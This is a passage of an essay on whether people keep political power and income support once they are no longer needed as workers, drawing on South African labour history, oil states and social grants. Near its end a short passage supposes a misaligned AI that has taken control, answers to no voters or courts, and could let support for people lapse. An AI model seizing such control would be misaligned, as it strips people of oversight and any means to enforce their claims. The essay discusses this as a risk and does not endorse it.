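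Companies could already take measurements that would narrow the range between a few years and several decades. The most useful would be how often a person has to help a robot and how many hours it works between failures. If robots at ordinary customers' sites rapidly came to need less help and ran longer between failures, that would suggest a short wait. Robots repairing unfamiliar machines in a test run by outsiders would suggest the same. In October 2026 Agility had commitments for nine customer sites, but customers had confirmed deployments at fewer than half of them. It wants up to 25 sites by the end of 2027. If it falls far short, or if GXO still has no return by 2029, the wait is probably longer.

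The best evidence on doubling times would come from factories where robots make robots. The Chinese company UBTech has opened one where humanoids assemble other humanoids, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*. But assembly is only the last step. People mine the metal, make the motors and keep the power on, so the figure to track is the total hours of human work that go into each robot.

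## Whether political power depends on being needed at work

While AI still needs people for physical work, they could refuse to do it until they got a share of the income or a say in how others use AI. If refusing to work were their only source of power, they would lose that power once robots could replace them. South Africa is a useful test of whether it is the only source, because the country's Black majority won the vote in 1994, when millions of them had no work to withhold.

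### How the homelands ended

By the late 1980s the homeland governments were struggling to stay in power. They had won over many teachers, clerks and police officers with good salaries, and used force against opponents. Both became more expensive as protest spread. Evans traces much of the protest to young people who had attended the homelands' new secondary schools and then found few jobs. Some had learned their politics from activists whom the South African government had banished to the homelands. In the resettlement townships of Sada and Ilinge, members of the banned African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, recruited young people through sports clubs. Women hid activists and carried messages and weapons.

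Soldiers seized power in Transkei in December 1987, and in Ciskei and Venda in 1990. South African troops reversed a coup in Bophuthatswana in 1988. Transkei's new ruler sided with the ANC, but Ciskei's soon turned against it. In September 1992 his troops fired on peaceful demonstrators at Bhisho, Ciskei's capital, killing 29 people and injuring more than 200.

The homeland governments eventually lost the support of their own employees. In the early 1990s, teachers and nurses went on strike for the same pay as their colleagues in the rest of South Africa. Pretoria paid for the rises to keep these governments going, which encouraged others to ask for more. In March 1994, a few weeks before the election, police strikes and a mutiny brought down the governments of Bophuthatswana and Ciskei, both of which had resisted rejoining South Africa. KwaZulu's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, agreed to take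 part in the election only after a last-minute deal that put the homeland's land in a trust under the Zulu king.

The police, teachers and nurses had leverage because the homeland governments could not run without them. The students and unemployed people lacked this leverage, but their years of protest had made the homelands much more expensive to govern.

### The strikes of 1973

In the rest of South Africa, Black workers had begun to show their strength twenty years earlier. On 9 January 1973, about 2,000 people stopped work at a brick and tile factory in Durban. Within three months, more than 60,000 had gone on strike, probably at more than 150 firms. Official reports had counted no more than about 2,000 African strikers in any year between 1962 and 1968. The fullest account is Turner's *The Durban Strikes 1973* (1974). The government banned Turner, an academic at the University of Natal,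 from the research while it was under way.

African workers could not legally strike, and no union had called them out. Many refused to elect anyone to negotiate for them, because they expected employers to punish whoever came forward. One worker explained that "if the whole firm goes on strike, we can't all be fired at once". Strikers commonly demanded R20 a week, when two-thirds of the workers Turner's team interviewed earned between R12 and R18. Most went back within days for an extra R1.50 to R2.50.

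Earlier strikes had gone much worse. In 1946, when 74,000 African miners walked out, the police broke the strike within four days and nine miners died. Turner blames such defeats on government repression and on how easily employers could replace unskilled workers. By 1973 some factory workers were harder to replace. At one of Durban's largest textile mills, only 11 per cent of the weekly-paid workers were unskilled. Three-quarters had jobs such as weaving and machine operating, which took up to a month's training and several more months of practice to do at full speed. An employer who sacked them all would have lost a lot of production, even if many people were looking for work.

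But the police also held back in 1973, apparently on orders from above, so the workers' skills may not have been the main reason they did better. The workers also could not hold out for long. When one group struck on a Friday, their employer told them they would be all right if they could strike for a month, but that they could manage only a day or two. They came to strike again on Monday, but he threatened to sack anyone who was not back at work on Tuesday, and they returned without a rise.

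### Rights for the workers employers needed

Factories needed workers who stayed long enough to learn the job. Times Higher Education's *The collapse of a contradiction* (2006), a review of Charles Feinstein's economic history of South Africa, explains that cheap, unskilled labour suited the mines but held back manufacturing. Poorly educated, malnourished and insecure workers produced less and were too poor to buy much of what the factories made. In 1976 police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, outside Johannesburg, and unrest spread across the country. Big companies then set up the Urban Foundation, which lobbied for better housing and secure residence for Black people in the cities.

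Employers had no such interest in most people in the homelands. According to Greenberg, when a recruiter asked for 300 workers in one Transkei district in 1978, 4,000 people turned up.

The government tried to treat these two groups differently. In 1979 a commission under P. J. Riekert proposed letting Africans with city residence rights change jobs and move between towns more freely, while punishing employers who hired anyone else. Another commission, under Nicholas Wiehahn, recommended legalising Black trade unions. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Trade Unions in South Africa*, the commission thought unions were coming anyway and would be easier to control if they were legal than if they were underground. The resulting law at first excluded migrant workers, but the government soon let them join too.

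This division did not last, although it should have if rights depended on usefulness. A factory worker with residence rights might have a wife in Ciskei and an unemployed brother who was in town illegally. Unions that had won recognition at work also began to demand the vote for everyone.

Parliament repealed influx control in 1986, when unemployment was high, so a shortage of workers cannot explain the decision. Greenberg had already described a system close to breaking down. More desperate people were coming to the cities without permission, enforcement was becoming more expensive, and officials disagreed about whether to tighten the controls or find another approach. Many saw the repeal as an admission that the pass laws had failed to keep Africans out of the cities. Evans points out that the government still controlled movement in other ways, such as treating citizens of the "independent"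 homelands as foreigners. But people whom employers did not want had gained more freedom to move, partly because so many of them had moved despite the controls.

### The mineworkers' strike of 1987

The National Union of Mineworkers was five years old when it called the largest strike in South Africa's history, which lasted three weeks. The mining companies had imposed pay rises of between 15 and 23 per cent, and the union wanted 30. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Mineworkers' Strike Ends in S. Africa*, the union said more than 340,000 of the country's 600,000 Black miners had joined the strike, while the Chamber of Mines put the number at no more than 240,000.

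Gold earned about half of South Africa's foreign exchange, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa mine strike is also test of political wills*, so the miners were withholding something the whole country needed. The strike may have cost the companies as much as $15 million a day in revenue, while the strikers lost at least $2.5 million a day in wages. Even so, the companies could afford to wait, whereas the union had no known strike fund and a miner who earned about $285 a month might be supporting five or six relatives.

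The companies could also replace the strikers. Anglo American, the largest of them, sacked at least 36,000 men and threatened to sack 20,000 more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* explains that plenty of other workers were available in the homelands and neighbouring countries. At some shafts the company hardly needed miners. About 3,000 men at an unprofitable Anglo American shaft ignored a warning that it would close unless they returned to work. Mail & Guardian's *7 000 miners face sacking* (1987) reported that they had queued all day for their final pay.

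Nine miners died during the strike, most of them in clashes with mine security guards. The union lost on pay and accepted the companies' offer, which came with better holiday pay and death benefits, but it got about 40,000 of the sacked men their jobs back. Its leader, Cyril Ramaphosa, who later became South Africa's president, called the result a stalemate.

Even so, officials said privately that they did not plan to remove the right to organise and strike. Some of them thought that legal unions kept strikes short and made agreements easier to reach. So the miners kept their legal rights after losing the strike. Twenty years later, IndustriALL's *9 August* (2007) called the strike a "decisive catalyst" in ending apartheid. As an international union federation, IndustriALL would be inclined to think so, but the strike did show employers how much disruption they could expect while Black workers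 had no vote.

### Why business accepted democracy

In *Forging Democracy from Below*, the political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood argues that Black South Africans won democracy by making apartheid too expensive for business. She compares South Africa with El Salvador, where poor people's resistance also ended in a negotiated settlement. In both countries the rich depended on the state to control workers by force, so under democracy they stood to lose that control as well as pay higher taxes. Employers who could have troublesome workers expelled from the city, for example, paid lower wages than free workers would have accepted.

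In South Africa, strikes and protests made this arrangement harder to maintain. Township revolts between 1984 and 1986 ended only when the government declared a severe state of emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists. That repression led other countries to tighten sanctions. The government could contain the resistance but not end it, so more business leaders concluded that they would do better under a democracy. They pressed the government to negotiate, which strengthened those inside it who were willing to compromise.

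Suppose, for example, that a company earns 100 a year under a peaceful apartheid and would earn 80 under democracy, because of higher wages and taxes. If strikes, boycotts and sanctions cost it 10 a year, it still earns 90 and prefers apartheid. If they cost it 30, it earns 70 and is better off with democracy.

A company that needs its workers loses more when they strike, but it also gains more from keeping their labour cheap and controlled. If machines reduced the advantage of apartheid in the example from 20 to 5, disruption costing 10 a year would be enough to make the company prefer ending it. Becoming less useful to employers could therefore make it easier for workers to win political rights, provided they could still cause disruption.

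Wood also explains that the two sides could reach a deal because employers and workers needed each other, and so both gained from ending the conflict. The opposition got the vote and accepted a market economy, while the rich got constitutional protection for most of what they owned. Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a similar bargain between the white economic elite and the new political leaders, which combined protection of private property with a commitment to economic transformation.

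Wood (2001) supports her argument in *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* with economic data and interviews with opposition leaders, officials and business representatives in both countries. But sustained resistance ended in democracy in both, so they cannot show how often it fails. Alemán and Yang's *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides*, which covers countries around the world between 1970 and 1999, found that transitions to democracy depended largely on a high level of opposition mobilisation, and that demands for redistribution were not enough to explain them. This supports Wood on the importance of protest, though not on the particular importance of workers.

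### Other pressures on the government

Foreign lenders may have frightened business as much as strikers did. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its loans to South African borrowers, and other lenders followed. That September the government suspended repayments on its foreign loans for four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black Mine Union Ends Strike in South Africa*. The same month, the chairman of Anglo American led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the ANC. They were worried about debt, sanctions and the township revolts, so their visit does not show which mattered most.

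The ANC's armed wing had bombed oil plants and a nuclear power station under construction. It never came close to defeating the army, but it made the government spend more on security and gave many young people a cause to join. The end of the Cold War also helped, because white leaders had less reason to fear that an ANC government would be communist and less hope that the West would support them against communism. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened.

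Without the revolts and the government's violent response, the banks would have had less reason to leave, and foreign governments less reason to impose sanctions. Much of the revolt was the work of students and unemployed people, who boycotted schools, shops and rents, and drove out local councillors who worked with the government. Wood herself includes the unemployed among the people who forced the change, and her argument is about people who could make apartheid expensive, whether or not an employer needed them.

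The settlement covered these people too. In April 1994 a widow in Dimbaza had the same vote as a skilled metalworker in Johannesburg. Negotiators could hardly have left her out. The ANC had campaigned for one person, one vote rather than a deal for workers, and excluding her would have meant keeping the homelands, which the government could no longer control. Her power came from belonging to a movement that included people with more leverage, and without them it might not have been enough.

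### States that live on oil

If people's political power depends on their work, states that can manage without that work should be less democratic. Oil states are the usual test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income.

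Ross suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the industrial and office jobs that help them organise. His figures gave some support to all three reasons, but only the third is directly about work.

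Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged these findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, rather than comparing countries with each other. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, for example, cannot show what oil does, because the two differed in many ways before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, and in some tests countries became more democratic.

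Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil had little effect on democracy before the 1970s because foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then took control of their oil industries, and Ross and Andersen found that oil wealth afterwards made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. It suggests that oil money helps rulers who already don't answer to voters, but we can infer less from it about how oil money affects an established democracy.

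Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money, which fits this reading. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still depends heavily on people's work and taxes. Venezuela shows that an established democracy is not always safe. It had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and he and his successor used oil revenue to help them stay in power while they weakened the courts and elections.

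In Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar, citizens typically get free health care and education, and many have secure government jobs, but they have little control over who governs them. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since the 1960s, but its ruler suspended it in 2024. Qatar held its first election for part of its legislature in 2021 and abolished these elections in 2024. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's rulers, whom citizens could still frighten, announced about $130 billion in extra spending rather than giving citizens the vote.

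These countries also have residents whose work is indispensable. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten people are foreigners, who build the towers, drive the taxis and clean the houses. For decades the law tied most of them to one employer, and those who lost their jobs usually had to leave. Their work has given them a wage but very little power, since they cannot vote or form independent unions. Their position resembles that of migrant workers under apartheid, and they are far less secure than the citizens, whose work the country needs much less.

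Within oil countries, work may affect which citizens have power. In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), Ross argued that oil wealth keeps women out of paid work, because oil economies have fewer of the export factories that often employ women, and because families with more income depend less on a second wage. He argued that women without paid work find it harder to organise. He pointed to Morocco and Tunisia, which had little oil and many women in textile factories, and where women had more political influence than in oil-rich Algeria. Pippa Norris replied in *Petroleum Patriarchy?* (2011) that cultural attitudes explain the differences between countries better than oil does.

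### How long workers' leverage would last

Workers could lose their leverage to AI some time before robots could do their jobs. Durban's weavers were hard to replace because their jobs took months to learn. If AI could guide untrained people through repairs, a power company could replace striking technicians in days, perhaps with office workers who had lost their own jobs to AI. The technicians would then be in much the same position as the miners of 1987, doing essential work that thousands of others were waiting to do.

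A strike would work best if it included the likely replacements, or if the strikers had enough money to hold out. Even then, a strike by chip workers in Taiwan might achieve little if factories elsewhere kept running. Unions and governments would need to prepare for this while many people still had jobs. The Durban strikers went on strike without a union, but most won only a small pay rise.

People without jobs could still cause disruption, as students in the homelands did. What they achieved would depend on how easily the state could suppress them. South Africa's government needed thousands of police officers and soldiers to suppress unrest. Those in Bophuthatswana and Ciskei eventually turned against their rulers, which robots that reliably obeyed their owners would not do.

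### Rights that outlasted the reason for them

Workers could use a short period of leverage to win rights that last longer than their jobs. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and they kept it when conscription ended. Black South Africans have also kept the vote, although the gold mines now employ fewer than 100,000 people, a fraction of their workforce in the 1980s.

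Rights that depend on having a job have been less durable than the vote. South Africa's constitution still protects the right to strike, but a miner whose shaft has closed cannot use it. The pay rises that the Durban strikers won were worth nothing to a weaver after she lost her job. People can use the vote to defend themselves whether or not they work, and politicians who want to abolish it have to overcome the people who hold it.

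A group can lose the vote while employers still need its work, if others control the courts, the police and the election rules. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,400 in 1904, after white politicians rewrote the state's constitution. Landowners needed Black workers in the cotton and sugar fields throughout those years. In 1936, when the mines were hiring as many Black workers as they could get, South Africa moved African voters in the Cape to a separate roll, on which they could elect only three white members of Parliament. It abolished those seats in 1959.

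Being needed at work has neither guaranteed people political rights nor been necessary for keeping them. It has helped people win rights when they were organised and hard to replace. The rights that lasted were mostly those that covered nearly everyone, in countries where no small group could easily take them away. But all these countries still needed most of their people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so they don't show whether the vote would survive in a country that needed almost nobody.

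## Whether support can last without jobs: South Africa since 1994

Since 1994 South Africa has had millions of voters whom no employer wants to hire. The government pays many of them, or someone they live with, a social grant, a regular cash payment funded mostly by taxes on people and companies with an income. Plans for a future with less work often propose the same arrangement, which South Africa has relied on for thirty years.

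### Jobs since the vote

The official unemployment rate was about 20 per cent in 1994. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 33.7 per cent, or 8.6 million people, according to IT-Online's *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* (2026). Among people under 35 it was 47.3 per cent. The official rate counts only people who have been looking for work. A broader measure, which adds mainly those who want a job but have stopped looking, stood at 44 per cent, or about 13.2 million people. In Mail & Guardian's *Third-quarter job gains fail to stem rising unemployment* (2026), the economist Duma Gqubule defends the broader measure by saying that "people can't search for jobs that don't exist". allAfrica reports that only 39.7 per cent of working-age people had a job of any kind.

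At the end of 2025, 79.7 per cent of unemployed people were in long-term unemployment, up from 66.9 per cent ten years earlier, according to Creamer Media's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026). Employers rarely hire people who have been out of work for years and live far from any factory, so more of the unemployed now resemble a surplus population than a reserve army.

The former homelands are still among the worst places to look for work, though the quarterly figures, which cover whole provinces, show this only roughly. HeadTopics' *South Africa's Q3 2026 Unemployment Rate Rises to 33.7%* (2026) gives the broader unemployment rate as 55 per cent in North West, which includes much of the old Bophuthatswana, and 49.2 per cent in KwaZulu-Natal. In the Western Cape, which had no homeland, it was 25.2 per cent. In 2013, Michael Noble and Gemma Wright used the 2001 census to map deprivation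 in small areas and found the worst of it concentrated in the former homelands.

The former homelands remained far from the jobs after their residents gained the vote. Many of Dimbaza's factories closed after the government withdrew the subsidies that had attracted them. People can now live where they like, and many have left for the cities, but a family that moves without a job may give up its own house for a shack.

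### What the grants pay

About 19 million people receive one of the permanent grants, and some 13 million of them are children. In 2025 the child support grant was R560 a month and the old-age pension about R2,315. The government had no grant for healthy adults of working age until 2020, when it introduced the temporary Social Relief of Distress grant during the Covid pandemic, at R350 a month. It now pays R370 to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

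The pension is well above what an old person needs for food, but the relief grant is far below the cost of food. Stats SA, the national statistics agency, calculates in *National Poverty Lines* (2026) that a person must spend R868 a month to get 2,100 kilocalories a day. The relief grant, at R370, covers 43 per cent of that. The agency warns that it did not design its poverty lines for setting grants, but they do show how little the grant buys. The campaigner Kelle Howson says in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) that the grant would now be over R470 if it had kept up with inflation.

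Many poor people don't get even this much. Anyone with an income above R624 a month does not qualify, although R624 does not buy enough food either. The government has acknowledged that as many as 18.3 million people could be eligible, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026), but it has budgeted for about 8 million.

Paying 8 million people R370 a month costs about R36 billion a year. The 2025 budget set aside about R285 billion for all social grants, roughly 11 per cent of government spending. Interest on the government's debt costs far more, at R441.5 billion in 2026–27, according to Mail & Guardian's *Budget 2026* (2026).

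### A pension that began under white rule

Parliament created South Africa's old-age pension in 1928 for white and Coloured people, and left Africans out partly because it assumed their families in the reserves would look after them. Employers used much the same assumption to justify low wages. In 1944 Parliament extended the pension to Africans at a much lower rate. According to the economist Servaas van der Berg, Africans made up 60 per cent of the pensioners in 1958 and received 19 per cent of the money.

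The gap between African and white pensions began to close in the 1970s. Van der Berg estimates that by 1993 the African pension was worth about five times as much as in 1970, after inflation, while the white pension had lost nearly a third of its value. That year the government paid everyone the same amount. It had narrowed the gap partly because paying pensions through the homeland administrations made those administrations look more like real governments. Ministers who claimed to have given up racial discrimination also found unequal pensions hard to defend. Many white people had private pensions by then, so the government lost few white votes by letting their state pension shrink.

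All this happened before the first election in which every African could vote, so votes alone cannot explain it. But the last steps came while the government was negotiating with the ANC and knew such an election was close.

In 1993 the maximum pension was R370 a month. Case and Deaton (1998) calculated in *Large Cash Transfers to the Elderly in South Africa* that this was about twice the median income per person in African families. Women could claim the pension from 60 and men from 65, if they were poor enough. Today's relief grant is, by coincidence, also R370 a month, but prices have risen about sixfold since 1993.

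Anne Case and Angus Deaton used a national survey from 1993 to find out who received the pension and what households did with it. Since pensioners seldom lived alone, much of the money reached poor households with children. Case and Deaton also tested whether families treated the pension differently from other income, for example by spending more of it on food or schooling. They had to account for the many other ways in which households with a pensioner differ from those without one. They concluded that "a rand is a rand", because they found no sign that families treated the pension differently.

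They supported the pension with reservations. In a passage quoted by the Mail & Guardian, they wrote that old people were "perhaps not the most obvious target for social transfers" in a country with so many unemployed adults and poor children.

In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (Duflo, 2003), Esther Duflo measured how the pension affected children's weight and height, and whether it mattered which grandparent received it. Children who lived with a pensioner were poorer on average than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. For height, she instead compared the gap between the two groups among younger children with the gap among older children. A child's height depends heavily on nutrition in the first years of life, and the government had begun to expand the African pension at the end of 1991, so younger children had spent more of those years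 with the extra money than older children had. If the pension improved their diet, the height gap should have been smaller among the younger children.

Girls did catch up when a woman received the pension. Duflo found little effect on boys, and no similar effect when the pensioner was a man. A household may spend money the same way whatever its source, as Case and Deaton found, but the results for children seem to depend on who receives it.

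The pension also helped younger adults find jobs. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in 2003 that men of working age worked less if they lived with a pensioner, but their survey left out people who had gone away to work. Ardington, Case and Hosegood followed households over time in *Labor supply responses to large social transfers* (2009) and found that when a pension arrived, more of the younger adults had jobs, and many had moved away to take them. The money supported migrants until their first wages came in, and a grandmother could look after the children.

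Grandmothers in the reserves had provided the same care for migrant workers' families. The state now pays for some of it, which fits White's suggestion that cash grants continue an old subsidy to employers in a new form.

### A rightful share

The anthropologist James Ferguson thinks the grants could be the start of something better than a subsidy. In his 2015 book *Give a Man a Fish*, he objects to the proverb about teaching a man to fish instead, because the lesson is useless where nobody needs another fisherman. Much of southern Africa has more workers than its employers want, and training them all will not change that.

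Ferguson would rather start from what people are owed. A country's wealth comes from its land and minerals and from the work of many generations, so no living person can claim to have made it alone. He therefore thinks everyone who belongs to the society has a "rightful share" of it, like a shareholder's dividend, which nobody has to earn by working or deserve by being poor. The families of the men who dug South Africa's gold have an obvious claim of this kind, even if the mines never hire any of them again.

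The relief grant goes further in this direction than anything South Africa had when Ferguson wrote, because healthy adults can claim it. But claimants must prove each month that they are destitute, which a shareholder would not have to do, and the government can end the grant by letting it expire.

Ferguson's argument gives people a claim but does not explain why anyone with power would honour it. The anthropologist Tania Li had addressed this in her 2010 article *To Make Live or Let Die?*, which discussed people in rural Asia who had lost their land and found no factory work. Employers had no use for them even as a reserve army of labour, so Li asked who would act to keep them alive. She compared India, where campaigners had won public programmes in the name of a right to food, with Indonesia, where the army and its allies had massacred the organised left in 1965, leaving hardly anyone to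 press a claim for the poor. Whether the poor survived depended on politics much more than on their usefulness to employers.

South Africa since 1994 is closer to Li's account of India than to her account of Indonesia. Unions and churches campaigned for a universal basic income in the early 2000s, and a group called #PayTheGrants is now fighting for the relief grant in court. Dimbaza in 1969 was closer to the Indonesian case, because the government had banned or jailed most of the people who might have spoken for its residents.

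The sociologist Jeremy Seekings and the economist Nicoli Nattrass are less willing to accept that so many people will stay out of work. In *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* (2005), they argue that the main divide is now between people with good jobs and people with none, rather than between white and Black people. Unions and large employers agree on wages that suit skilled workers and productive companies. Those agreements can also bind small firms that would otherwise hire unskilled people at lower wages. The unemployed are not represented in these talks, and the poorest often have no working relative who could recommend them to an employer.

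Seekings and Nattrass later studied clothing factories in Newcastle, a town near the old KwaZulu homeland, where officials tried to close firms that paid less than the legal minimum. Many workers wanted to keep their jobs despite the low pay. Union officials answered that if Newcastle paid less, factories elsewhere would have to cut wages too, and that a worker's wage often supports several unemployed relatives. Both points are fair, but neither helps a person whose relatives are all out of work.

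Ferguson could be partly right, and so could Seekings and Nattrass, since lower entry wages might create some jobs but not 13 million. Where AI or robots could do the work for less than a person needs to live on, Seekings and Nattrass's remedy would fail, but Ferguson's would still apply.

Critics on the left complain that the grants keep poor people quiet without redistributing land or wealth. The political economist Patrick Bond has called them tokenistic. The geographer Erin Torkelson showed how lenders could profit from them. The company the state hired to distribute grants belonged to a group that also sold loans, and it deducted repayments before people received their money.

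These criticisms fit the relief grant much better than the pension. A payment of R370 cannot lift anyone out of poverty, and the government may find it a cheap way to avoid unrest. The pension is several times larger, and it improved children's growth and helped their parents find work. Neither payment gave the former homelands an economy of their own.

### What keeps the money coming

Politicians have kept the relief grant going for six years because they fear losing votes if they end it, but they are reluctant to make it generous, and it is still too small to cover food. Its only increase, from R350 to R370, came in April 2024, weeks before a national election. In early 2026 President Ramaphosa announced that the grant would become permanent. GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) reports that in October the finance minister extended the grant by another year, to March 2028, but did not repeat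 Ramaphosa's announcement.

People who are refused a grant can also go to court. The constitution gives everyone who cannot support themselves a right to "appropriate social assistance" (quoted in forgood's *New Food Poverty Line Exposes Extreme SRD Grant Inadequacies*). In 2004 the Constitutional Court ruled, in a case brought by Mozambicans settled in South Africa, that permanent residents from other countries had this right too. The ruling makes the grants less exclusive than Ferguson's critics, and Drago and Laine, would expect.

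In January 2025 a High Court judge found that the rules for the relief grant unlawfully excluded people who should get it. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant over time and let people with somewhat higher incomes apply. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, campaigners say the state's databases wrongly exclude people at a rate of 33 per cent and officials reject 99 per cent of appeals. The government appealed, and by late November 2026 the higher court had not ruled. Damons writes that the Treasury has insisted on holding back a policy for permanent income support until the court rules.

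The Treasury also doubts that the country could afford such a policy, and it can cite the constitution, which requires the state to provide social assistance only "within its available resources". Those resources still come largely from people with jobs, since income tax on individuals is the government's largest source of revenue. Each worker who loses a job may both stop paying this tax and start claiming assistance.

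Taxes on mining profits are another way to fund grants. The Mail & Guardian points out that higher mining profits can raise tax revenue without creating jobs or raising household incomes, and in 2026 they helped the government's finances. A very profitable mine with few workers resembles an AI company in this respect. But the Treasury expects much of the extra revenue to fade as mineral prices change, and pensioners need money for food every month.

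### Paying people from AI income

Irwin and colleagues' token tax and Drago and Laine's public fund, both described earlier, would raise money from AI instead of from workers. South Africa's figures give an idea of how much AI income each would need.

Raising the relief grant to the food poverty line for the 8 million people who now receive it would cost about R48 billion more a year. A 10 per cent token tax would cover this only if people and companies in South Africa bought R480 billion worth of tokens a year, more than the government pays in interest. That is hard to imagine now, but it could happen if AI did a large part of the country's work. By then, many more than 8 million people might need the money.

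A public fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value a year would need about R1.7 trillion to give the same 8 million people R868 a month. The government already owes 78 per cent of GDP and could hardly borrow that much to buy shares. It could force companies to hand over shares instead, but the most valuable AI companies are American or Chinese, and a South African court cannot give orders to their governments.

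Countries with large AI companies would be better placed, because their courts could enforce a claim against those companies. A fund would also fit Ferguson's idea better than the relief grant does, because people would own something and not have to apply for it every year. The fund would still need a government that obeyed its courts and could lose an election.

If a misaligned AI had taken control, none of these conditions would protect anyone. It would not have to win an election, and no police force could make it obey a judge. It would not need people's taxes or work. Campaigners could still say that everyone was owed a share, but would have no way to collect it. The AI itself would then be the only answer to Li's question about who would act to keep people alive.

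The pension shows that people can receive real support from rulers they did not choose. Africans received it for fifty years, although they had no enforceable right to it and most could not vote. But the payments became generous only as the white government grew weaker and needed African consent to a settlement. An AI building robots would grow stronger, so generous payments would be most likely at the beginning, and people would have less reason each year to expect them to continue.
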